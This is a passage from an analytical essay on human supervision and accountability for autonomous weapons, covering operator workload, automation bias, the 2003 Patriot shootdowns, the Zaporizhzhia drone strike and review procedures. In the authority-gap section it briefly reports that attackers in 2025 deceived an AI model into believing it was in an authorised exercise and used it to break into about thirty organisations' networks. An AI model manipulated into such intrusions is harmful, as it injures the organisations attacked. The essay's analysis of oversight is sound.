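| Vehicles | Share of his time filled | Mean wait before he starts on a request |
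|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 24 seconds |
| 2 | 33% | 1 minute |
| 3 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 4 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 10 minutes |
| 6 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from three vehicles to four adds two minutes to the wait, and going from four to five adds six. The operator is free a third of the time, which keeps the queue short and gives him his only chance to look for problems that no vehicle has reported. A staff officer may mistake this free time for spare capacity to supervise a fifth vehicle.

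With only three vehicles, a 12-second warning has an even chance of arriving while the supervisor is dealing with something else. Software can move urgent warnings to the front of the queue, but he still has to stop what he is doing and make sense of a new scene. Real requests also come in bunches. If fog makes all five vehicles request help at once, the last one waits eight minutes.

Trials in which one person directs many drones seem more encouraging. In 2021, at the final field exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme, one commander directed a swarm of more than 100 small aircraft and ground robots around a mock town. Researchers from Oregon State University used body sensors to estimate the commander's workload. It often passed their threshold for overload, though only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions.

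However, the swarm commander gave tactics to groups of robots, such as surrounding a building, rather than answering requests from each robot. Software worked out which robot went where. So the trial is good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm, but it doesn't show that one person can check each of the swarm's attacks. A few minutes of overload may do no harm in an exercise, but in combat an overloaded commander could miss a munition's entire dive, which takes only 12 seconds.

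Boardman and McNeish accept that the number of systems may exceed what people can supervise, which leaves only limits set beforehand.

### Automation bias and loss of attention

Even an operator with enough time may use it poorly. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's recommendation more than is warranted. An operator with this bias might look at an image of a tractor, see the machine's label "howitzer", and approve the attack. An operator whose attention has lapsed may not look at the image at all.

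*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment that compares people at West Point, the US Military Academy, with the general public. Each participant classifies ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. Participants then receive a high- or low-confidence recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst. The recommendation may be wrong, and they can keep or change their first answer. A control group gets no recommendation.

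This design distinguishes automation bias, in which people give up a right answer for the machine's wrong one, from algorithm aversion, in which they reject the machine's right answer. Including a human analyst shows whether people defer to machines in particular or to advice in general. Weapon designers could borrow from this design by making operators classify a target before the software reveals its answer, although they would need more than a few seconds to classify it and then consider the software's answer.

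Horowitz and his colleague Lauren Kahn used a similar aircraft task in a 2024 study of 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, and those who knew a little were the most inclined to trust it too much. The bias levelled off among people with the most knowledge. If soldiers are similar, a short introductory course could leave them trusting AI too much.

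It is unclear how far such results apply to trained operators. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had little stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, and these included all four that found none. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the system's advice.

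A soldier supervising a weapon has plenty of incentive, so he may well do better than an online worker paid by the task. But an army can create the bias by training him to trust the machine and rewarding him for speed.

The more reliable the machine is, the less attention its operator pays. On the figures assumed for the colonel's ten-hour search, an operator would see one wrongful attack in about 50 hours of watching. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

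Vane wrote this to the Army Research Laboratory, where the psychologist John Hawley had worked on air-defence systems for decades. Hawley thinks people are very poor at monitoring a machine for long periods and then intervening. They notice abnormal events late, and then need more time to work out what is happening. Airport security services deal with a similar problem by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans, which keeps staff alert and shows how much they miss. A force could do the same with false targets in exercises.

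### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Vane was asking about Patriot, the US Army's system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. A person must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode Patriot launches unless someone stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery automatically signalled the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado. US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had acted within their procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

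The Royal Air Force's inquiry, reported in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found fault with the procedures themselves. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that its crew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They also had no codes for a second identification system that every coalition aircraft used.

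The Army had trained the Patriot crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The difference matters because a crew with a minute could have asked the neighbouring battery whether it recognised the aircraft.

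Commanders then wanted a second look before every launch. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that they left Patriot in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once a launcher was ready. The missile homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be nearby and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

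According to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the military investigation found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. In Hawley's account, the director had time to decide and the batteries obeyed him. The director either did not know which mode they were in or had forgotten what that mode would do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defence, reported that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the campaign and that Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, none of which did any damage. The two wrongful shootdowns amount to about one in 20,000 sorties, but they were also 18 per cent of the 11 targets that US Patriot units engaged. As with the sensor above a city, this share was high because nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

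The board recommended giving operators more control, but accepted that a largely automatic system suits a heavy missile attack. After the second shootdown, the Air Force went much further and forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific approval. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a unit to get approval. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

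More control also helps only if operators have the skill to use it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing describing how Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and their skill at keeping track of aircraft had deteriorated. The Army later added people to check engagement decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. In 2017 Hawley still considered the training too short, and reported that similar incidents continued in operational tests. He concluded that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever policy requires.

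### The authority gap

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, describes an "authority gap" between the authority a commander holds and what a machine does in the seconds before anyone can intervene. He argues that if the machine acts by default and finishes before a person can react, it has acted without authority, and the commander is responsible for the consequence of a decision they never made.

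That claim goes too far when the commander made the decision beforehand. A captain who has approved Aegis's firing conditions has authorised the launches that meet them. The gap is real when a force relies on a supervisor to supply judgement missing from the order. If the lieutenant does not mention buses because someone will be watching the video, and that person has two seconds to decide, nobody has properly considered what the system should do about a bus.

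Oktenli adds that a series of harmless steps can end in harm. The colonel's aircraft might move to the edge of its box for a better view, descend below the cloud and turn towards a farm, all within its order. An operator who approves each step separately may never notice that together they could cause harm. The F/A-18 shootdown is another example, since automatic mode and a ready launcher were each safe without the other.

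He also doubts that a machine's own safeguards will hold against an enemy who can feed it false information. In 2025, attackers convinced an AI model that it was running an authorised defensive exercise and used it to break into computer networks. They targeted about thirty organisations.

His remedy is a separate mechanism, outside the AI system and preferably in hardware, that controls whether the machine may act. Before a serious action, the machine would have to wait a set time for authorisation and abort if none came. It could still collect data or change position by itself, but a strike near protected civilian buildings would need a person's approval.

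This rule would be a large improvement for the munition with 12 seconds to impact, because the munition would break off the attack if the operator were slow, distracted or cut off. Like other rules that make a weapon hold fire, it suits ship defence badly, and an enemy can exploit it by jamming.

Keeping the launchers on standby in 2003 was a barrier of roughly this kind, and it failed because the officer who removed it did not realise he was ordering an attack. Any mechanism that waits for permission should therefore make unmistakably clear what the person is authorising, so a button that fires a missile should never be marked "ready".

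### Humans as handlers

An operator who cannot follow a machine's reasoning may still be able to learn its habits. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that soldiers who work with autonomous and opaque systems should see themselves as handlers instead of users. His model is the combat assault dog, which is well trained but may still disobey, unlike the thermostat in his other comparison, which does what its owner sets it to do. The handler cannot see into the dog's mind but can often sense when it is about to misbehave.

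Wood argues that trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency. A pet owner may trust their pet more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. Pilots and tank commanders also learn to sense when something is wrong with their machines before they can say what it is.

Handlers would therefore start working with a system while engineers were still training it. They would see the data and the early mistakes, and try to trick or break the system to find its limits. In the field, an officer could order a mission, but handlers would have to halt any strike they judged unlawful or too dangerous. They would also be responsible for what the system did. Afterwards, they would help the technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining.

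This would address much of what went wrong with Patriot's crews, who had practised routines but seen too few cases where the computer was wrong. It would also be expensive, because armies move people between posts every few years and handlers take their knowledge with them.

Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs fails in several ways. A dog's mistake is usually limited to one occasion, but a software fault may affect every machine on the same network. Dogs go wrong through fear or frenzy, and machines through programming errors, jamming or corrupted training data, so a handler has to look for different warning signs. A machine can at best imitate the sincere attachment that a dog can show.

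Soldiers may still become attached to the machine. One soldier, in tears, brought a damaged bomb-disposal robot to a repair shop and asked the staff to put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to recover one. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the software and loading it into whichever vehicle is available, so that the handler can sacrifice the vehicle without losing his partner. Wood expects every generation of soldiers to have trouble balancing trust and detachment.

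Other differences between dogs and machines matter more for supervision. A handler can watch his dog's ears and posture, while an operator sees only what engineers chose to put on his screen. Dogs also do not change overnight, but a software update can change a machine enough to make months of familiarity misleading. Operators familiar with a machine that nearly always works also tend to become complacent, as Hawley describes. Wood insists that handlers try to break the system, which is the best protection against this complacency if they do it again after every update.

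### Human judgment and human error

The proposal assumes that human judgement is valuable at the last moment. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, defends that view with an account of his own mistake. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Afghan mountains, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded.

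Ramos thinks software might have helped him by comparing the reports and pointing out contradictions, but he objects to letting it make the decision. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which from behaviour and context. Software compares pixels with patterns it has learned, and he does not believe that more data or computing power will turn this into judgement. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are simpler.

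People misidentify targets too, as Ramos did despite having experienced soldiers, air support and good communications. In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown and a near miss to a combination of problems, some of them systemic. The Navy released its findings a year later (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment*, 2025).

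Settling this argument would require comparing people and machines in the same conditions, not just listing accidents. Machines might well be better at recognising a type of tank but worse at recognising a surrender. Ramos's exception for the sky also looks too broad, since both Patriot errors happened there, among thousands of friendly flights.

His argument is most convincing for scenes like the one he describes, where the meaning of what someone is doing matters more than what he looks like. But it supports relying on a person who knows the place and has time to think, and gives little support to relying on an operator who sees the child on a screen for eight seconds and has four other vehicles to supervise.

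### Signs that supervision has become nominal

Boardman and McNeish use the term "nominal human control" when a person is included mainly to satisfy policy and has too little time, understanding or power to affect what happens. That person may also be blamed. A force can look for signs of nominal control before an accident.

| Sign | How to check |
|---|---|
| Operators approve nearly everything, including planted mistakes | Insert false targets in exercises and count how many the operators reject |
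| They approve faster than anyone could examine the image | Compare recorded decision times with the time a careful check takes |
| Warnings wait longer than the time left to act on them | Record both times for every warning |
| An operator cannot state the system's mode, or what it will do if he does nothing | Ask him during an exercise, without notice |
| Nobody has recently used the stop command | Send one in every exercise and time the response |
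| Officers question those who stop attacks but never those who approve them | Review what followed the last few decisions of each kind |
| Each operator gets more machines without a new trial | Compare present numbers with those in the last trial |

A high approval rate is weak evidence of careful supervision, because an operator should approve most of a good system's proposals. Mistakes planted among the proposals help distinguish a careful operator from one who approves everything.

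If a force finds several of these signs, it can give each operator fewer machines, lengthen the warning before an attack or retrain the crew. If none of that is possible before the mission, the commander should assume that nobody will be watching and write the order with the same narrower target, smaller area and shorter time she would set for a weapon out of contact.

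## Recording, investigating and answering for what was done

At 06:25, during its one-hour mission, the colonel's aircraft fires its missile and destroys a tracked combine harvester, killing the two people in the cab. It then loses contact and crashes on the way home. The software may have mistaken the harvester for a howitzer. A staff officer may have loaded the wrong annex, so the aircraft was searching for the wrong target. Or the operator may have seen the mistake and sent a stop command that jamming blocked. The wrecked harvester would look the same in each case, but different people would be responsible and a different fix would be needed.

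### The records a review needs

| Record | Question it answers | How it may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| The order and its amendments | What did the commander permit, and when? | The copy aboard burns; nobody wrote down a change made by radio |
| Software version and settings | Was this the software that testers and lawyers had approved? | An update overwrites the old version on the remaining aircraft |
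| Sensor data | What was in front of the aircraft? | The files are too large to transmit and burn with the aircraft |
| Classifications | What did the software take the object for, and how confidently? | They may exist only in working memory, which empties when the power fails |
| Messages | Who knew what, and whom did they tell? | Nobody recorded the voice radio |
| Operator actions | What did the operator see and do, and how long did he take? | The ground station saves his commands but not what was on his screen |
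| Link status | Could anyone have intervened? | The ground station's log survives, but the aircraft's record of what it received does not |

A loitering munition that works as intended destroys most of its own records. The force should therefore store copies of the order and the software before launch, where the launching unit cannot alter them. It should also synchronise the munition's clock with the operator's, because a ten-second difference can make a stop command that came too late look as if it came in time.

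The last moments before an attack are the hardest to preserve. The aircraft could send a still image just before it fires, along with the classification, position and time. Over a weak link of 50 kilobits a second, a 20-kilobyte image takes about three seconds to send and the other data adds almost nothing, while an hour of ordinary video would take more than three days. But the transmission may reveal the aircraft's position, and jamming may block it. A memory card in a strong case might survive the crash, but the enemy may find it first. Encryption would prevent the enemy from reading the card, but outside investigators would also need the key.

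An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a hypothetical case in which a commander has ninety seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a partner country's software. It proposes that the operator state four things aloud: the recommendation, the software's confidence level, the model that produced it and where the data came from. The commander acknowledges each before authorising the strike, so they create much of the record as they work. The unit would decide beforehand who convenes a review and how long to keep the records. A coalition partner may hold the model and its logs, so the force also needs an agreement on access to them before anything goes wrong.

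The same article discusses Lavender, an Israeli system that helped to produce lists of targets in Gaza. In April 2024 two news outlets, drawing on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that staff approved its recommendations after about twenty seconds. The Israeli military called the reported figures baseless and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. A log of when each recommendation opened on an officer's screen and when the officer approved it would largely settle how long approvals took, but a review would have to examine separately how carefully officers considered them.

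### The strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On the evening of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. In its first statement, carried by RegioNews, the regional military administration reported two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy, but did not mention how the drone had found its target. The death toll later rose to three: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

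Seven weeks after the strike, the New York Times reported that an artificial intelligence system had guided the drone. Meduza's summary of that investigation, *NYT* (2026), attributes the findings to Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. They had examined the wreckage of this drone and other Molniya drones.

The investigators reported these physical findings:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
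- They contained a Jetson Orin, a small civilian computer made by Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted and held images of the terrain.
- Its code showed, according to the experts, which kinds of target the software could recognise.

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Nvidia confirmed the newspaper's photographs showed its module. But reporters took those photographs inside two other drones, and the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians.

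The investigators inferred that the computer chose the target. The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end. They are much weaker evidence that software chose the target, because a drone that flies to a fixed point by comparing the ground with stored images also needs a camera and a computer but no antenna. The code is better evidence, but it shows what the software could do, which may differ from what it did that evening. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had found a similar Molniya before the strike. He thought only that it might be a sign of autonomy under development, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*.

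Published accounts also differ on how much the operators decided. The Insider reports that operators sent the drone to that particular petrol station and the software then looked for propane tanks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that operators programmed it to destroy the tanks, which would mean people also chose the type of target. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* says operators sent it only towards the area.

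If The Insider's version is right, a person chose the place, and the first legal question is whether he could lawfully attack it. A petrol station may be a lawful target if it supplies military vehicles, but not if it serves only motorists. The same question would arise if a pilot had flown the drone all the way. The Insider also reports that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before it reached the station's tanks, so the three people may have died because of bad navigation, regardless of who or what chose the tanks.

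Four records would settle most of this. The mission file would show whether the operators had entered a fixed point, a list of target types or an area to search. The classification log and last images would show whether the software had locked on to a tank, a car or nothing. The software version would show whether this drone was running the code found in other wrecks. The Russian order and related messages would show why someone chose a petrol station and how many civilians they expected to be there.

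Ukraine may already have part of the mission file, since officials say experts have read terrain images from the computer. Independent examiners would need access to the same module. Help Net Security calls for international rules on reporting incidents, forensic investigation, and ways to tell deliberate attacks on civilians from negligent ones. Telling the two apart would be especially useful here, but it depends on the order and messages, which only Russia has.

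The unit that launched the drone has not been publicly identified either. In a press release carried by Interfax-Ukraine, a Ukrainian maker of interceptor drones linked the new Molniyas on this front to Russia's 50th unmanned systems brigade. The company called this information preliminary and was describing drones shot down in June. Until investigators identify the unit, they cannot tell which commander to investigate.

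### Orders, subordinates and states

A commander who knowingly orders an unlawful attack is directly liable for it. If a Russian officer ordered a strike on a petrol station that he knew served only civilians, he committed a war crime, even if software guided the weapon over the last kilometre. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that the operators chose a category of target and no particular victim. But the law has never required an attacker to choose individual victims to be liable, as when an artillery officer shells a crowded market.

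It is harder to convict a commander who aimed at a lawful target and killed civilians through carelessness. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires that a person meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A commander who launches a weapon with little idea of what it will hit might therefore be convicted under the tribunal's standard but not under the Court's.

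In law, command responsibility concerns crimes committed by other people. Under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, commanders must prevent and report their subordinates' violations. A commander can be liable for failing to take all feasible steps to prevent or punish a violation if he knew, or had information from which he should have concluded, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit it.

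Many writers use the term more loosely, which causes confusion. Devitt, for example, uses it for a commander's moral and legal responsibility for a system she deploys. The Cove cites Articles 86 and 87 as the legal basis for reviewing strikes that software recommended. The articles are a poor basis for such reviews, because a commander who approves a recommendation has made her own decision and is directly responsible for it.

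A machine does not easily fit the role of subordinate. War crimes require a guilty state of mind, and nobody has shown that a munition has intentions. If it kills a surrendering crew, no subordinate has committed a crime that the commander failed to prevent, and he cannot punish the munition or hand it to a prosecutor. The rule still covers his human subordinates. If the colonel learns that his operators have been widening the target description without permission and lets them continue, he may be liable for the unlawful attacks that follow.

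Governments could write a parallel rule for a commander who keeps using a weapon after learning that it attacks civilians. He may already be directly liable, since each strike on civilians makes the next one easier to foresee. Beskrestnov told a briefing that dozens of these Molniyas were attacking on the Zaporizhzhia front every day, Glavcom reports. A Russian commander who sends them towards a town after the petrol station strike would find it hard to argue that he could not have foreseen such deaths.

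A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is found guilty, and it owes compensation when they break the law of war. If the attack on the petrol station was unlawful, Russia is responsible for it whether the fault lay with a general, a programmer or no one in particular. In practice, victims may wait decades for compensation, if they receive any, and knowing that the state might have to pay probably does little to make a brigade commander more careful.

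### Whether autonomy leaves a responsibility gap

According to the responsibility gap argument, an autonomous machine can do something that would be a crime if a soldier did it, without anyone deserving the blame. The usual reply, which supporters of meaningful human command also make, is that people designed, tested, bought and launched the machine. That is true, and it shows that people helped to cause what the machine did, but blame also requires that at least one of them acted badly.

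A designer, a tester, a lawyer, a planner and the colonel himself all had a part in the colonel's mission. Suppose each accepted an independent 1 per cent chance that something in his own part would lead to a wrongful attack, and each was right to think this reasonable in war. The chance that at least one of the five things goes wrong is 1 − 0.99⁵, or almost 5 per cent, which none of them agreed to. If it was somebody's job to add up the risks and he neglected it, he is to blame. If it was nobody's job, no one in the chain of human decisions is obviously to blame, except perhaps whoever organised the work that way.

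The same thing happens without autonomy. In August 2021, an American strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. People made every decision in that strike, with hours of video in front of them. A US Air Force investigation found mistakes and poor communication but no violation of the law, a conclusion one can doubt, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

A gunner who sees raised hands and fires anyway is guilty of murder, however careful everyone above him was. If an autonomous munition replaces the gunner and strikes someone who is surrendering, there is no longer a person at the end of the chain whose guilt is plain. There may be nobody to blame if the designers and the commander took proper care. If one of them was careless, that person is responsible, but the fault may be negligence, which military discipline can punish more easily than a war crimes court can.

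The accountability gap is real but narrower than critics suggest. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that machine-learning systems can behave in ways their designers did not foresee, which widens the gap. But a commander who knows this about a weapon can foresee trouble in general, if not in detail, and would be at fault for sending it among civilians.

He also argues that nobody can verify what a jammed drone saw, even after the strike. That is more a lack of evidence than a lack of guilt. If the drone that attacked the harvester left no log, the colonel's staff officer may well have loaded the wrong annex without anyone ever finding out. A force that keeps poor records will seem to have more blameless accidents than it really has.

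His proposal to make manufacturers liable would close part of the gap. A company that hid a known fault is culpable in the ordinary sense. Governments could go further and require companies to compensate victims without proof of fault, as some countries do for defective products. The families in the field would then receive compensation, though nobody would have been found guilty.

### The moral crumple zone

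When blame is hard to place, people tend to blame whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, an operator with little real control over an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system, its makers and the people who decided how to use it.

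A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber for doing too little to counter the inattention that automation is known to produce.

Supervisors of weapons risk the same treatment. Suppose an operator supervising five aircraft has a few seconds' warning and fails to press the stop button. The log records that failure to the tenth of a second, but the decision to give him five aircraft may appear only in a staffing plan written months earlier, if anyone wrote it down. Investigators who start with the most detailed record will therefore start with the operator. The review should also record how many machines he was supervising, how long warnings had been waiting, how long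 the link delay was, and who set these conditions.

Investigators can replay the recorded scene to other trained operators without telling them how it ended. An operator who takes eight seconds on average to decide would stop the attack only about one time in four if he had six seconds. If most of his colleagues also fail to stop it in the replay, punishing him will not prevent the next death, and the people who allowed only six seconds have more to explain than he does. If nearly all of them stop the attack, his own conduct deserves a closer look. The replay slightly overstates how often operators would stop a real attack, because operators in a test expect something to happen.

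Operators will also be more candid if what they tell a safety review cannot be used to prosecute them. Civil aviation keeps safety investigations separate from criminal ones for this reason. An army could do the same, provided prosecutors get the order, the logs and the other physical evidence, so that the safety review cannot be used to hide a crime.

### Renewing, narrowing, suspending or withdrawing

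Whoever reviews the harvester strike has to decide what happens to the authorisation, whether or not anyone is to blame. This is one workable way to divide the decisions.

| Decision | Finding that would justify it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend | A death or a broken limit that nobody can yet explain | Anyone who may cancel the order, at once |
| Renew | Everything worked as intended, and the risk is still lawful and acceptable | The commander above the colonel |
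| Narrow | The fault appears only in some conditions, such as farmland at harvest time | The commander above the colonel, with testers and lawyers |
| Withdraw | The software cannot reliably tell harvesters from howitzers, or no limit would make its use safe enough | The officials who approved the weapon for service |

The colonel may suspend his own order, but he should not decide whether to renew it, because he would be judging his own decision. How far a suspension extends should depend on the suspected cause. If a staff officer loaded the wrong annex, only this headquarters needs to stop. If the software is at fault, every unit with the same version has the same fault, and somebody with authority over all of them has to suspend its use until testers have found the cause.

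Suspension has drawbacks, as the Air Force's restrictions on Patriot did in 2003. While the aircraft is grounded, the enemy guns can shell the crossing. Whoever suspends it should tell the colonel what he may use instead and set a date for the review's findings. If that date passes without an explanation, the authorisation should stay suspended until someone signs a new one.

Renewing the authorisation can be the right decision even after two deaths. If the colonel was right to estimate a 2 per cent chance of a wrongful attack per mission, the chance of at least one in his first five missions was about 10 per cent. One such attack is therefore weak evidence that the estimate was wrong. Under the same estimate, the chance of wrongful attacks on at least two of the five missions was only about 0.4 per cent, so a second would be a strong reason to reject it. Reviewers also have to consider whether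 the military purpose still justifies the risk now that two people have died.

Narrowing the authorisation works only if the new limit matches the cause and the machine can detect it. The reviewers might ban searches of farmland during the harvest months, which a planner can enforce with a map and a calendar. An instruction to "take more care near farms" would not work, because it gives the machine no limit to detect. If engineers repair the software instead, the weapon is no longer the one that testers and lawyers examined. The Cove urges Australia to define when updating or retraining decision-support software requires a new legal review, and the case is at least as strong for software that selects targets itself.

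Withdrawing an authorisation ends it for every unit, but carrying out the withdrawal takes time. Copies of the software will still be in aircraft, store rooms and lorries near the front, where the order to stop may not arrive for days. The officials who withdraw the authorisation need a list of every machine that carries that version of the software, and a named person in each unit who confirms that the listed machines there can no longer fire.
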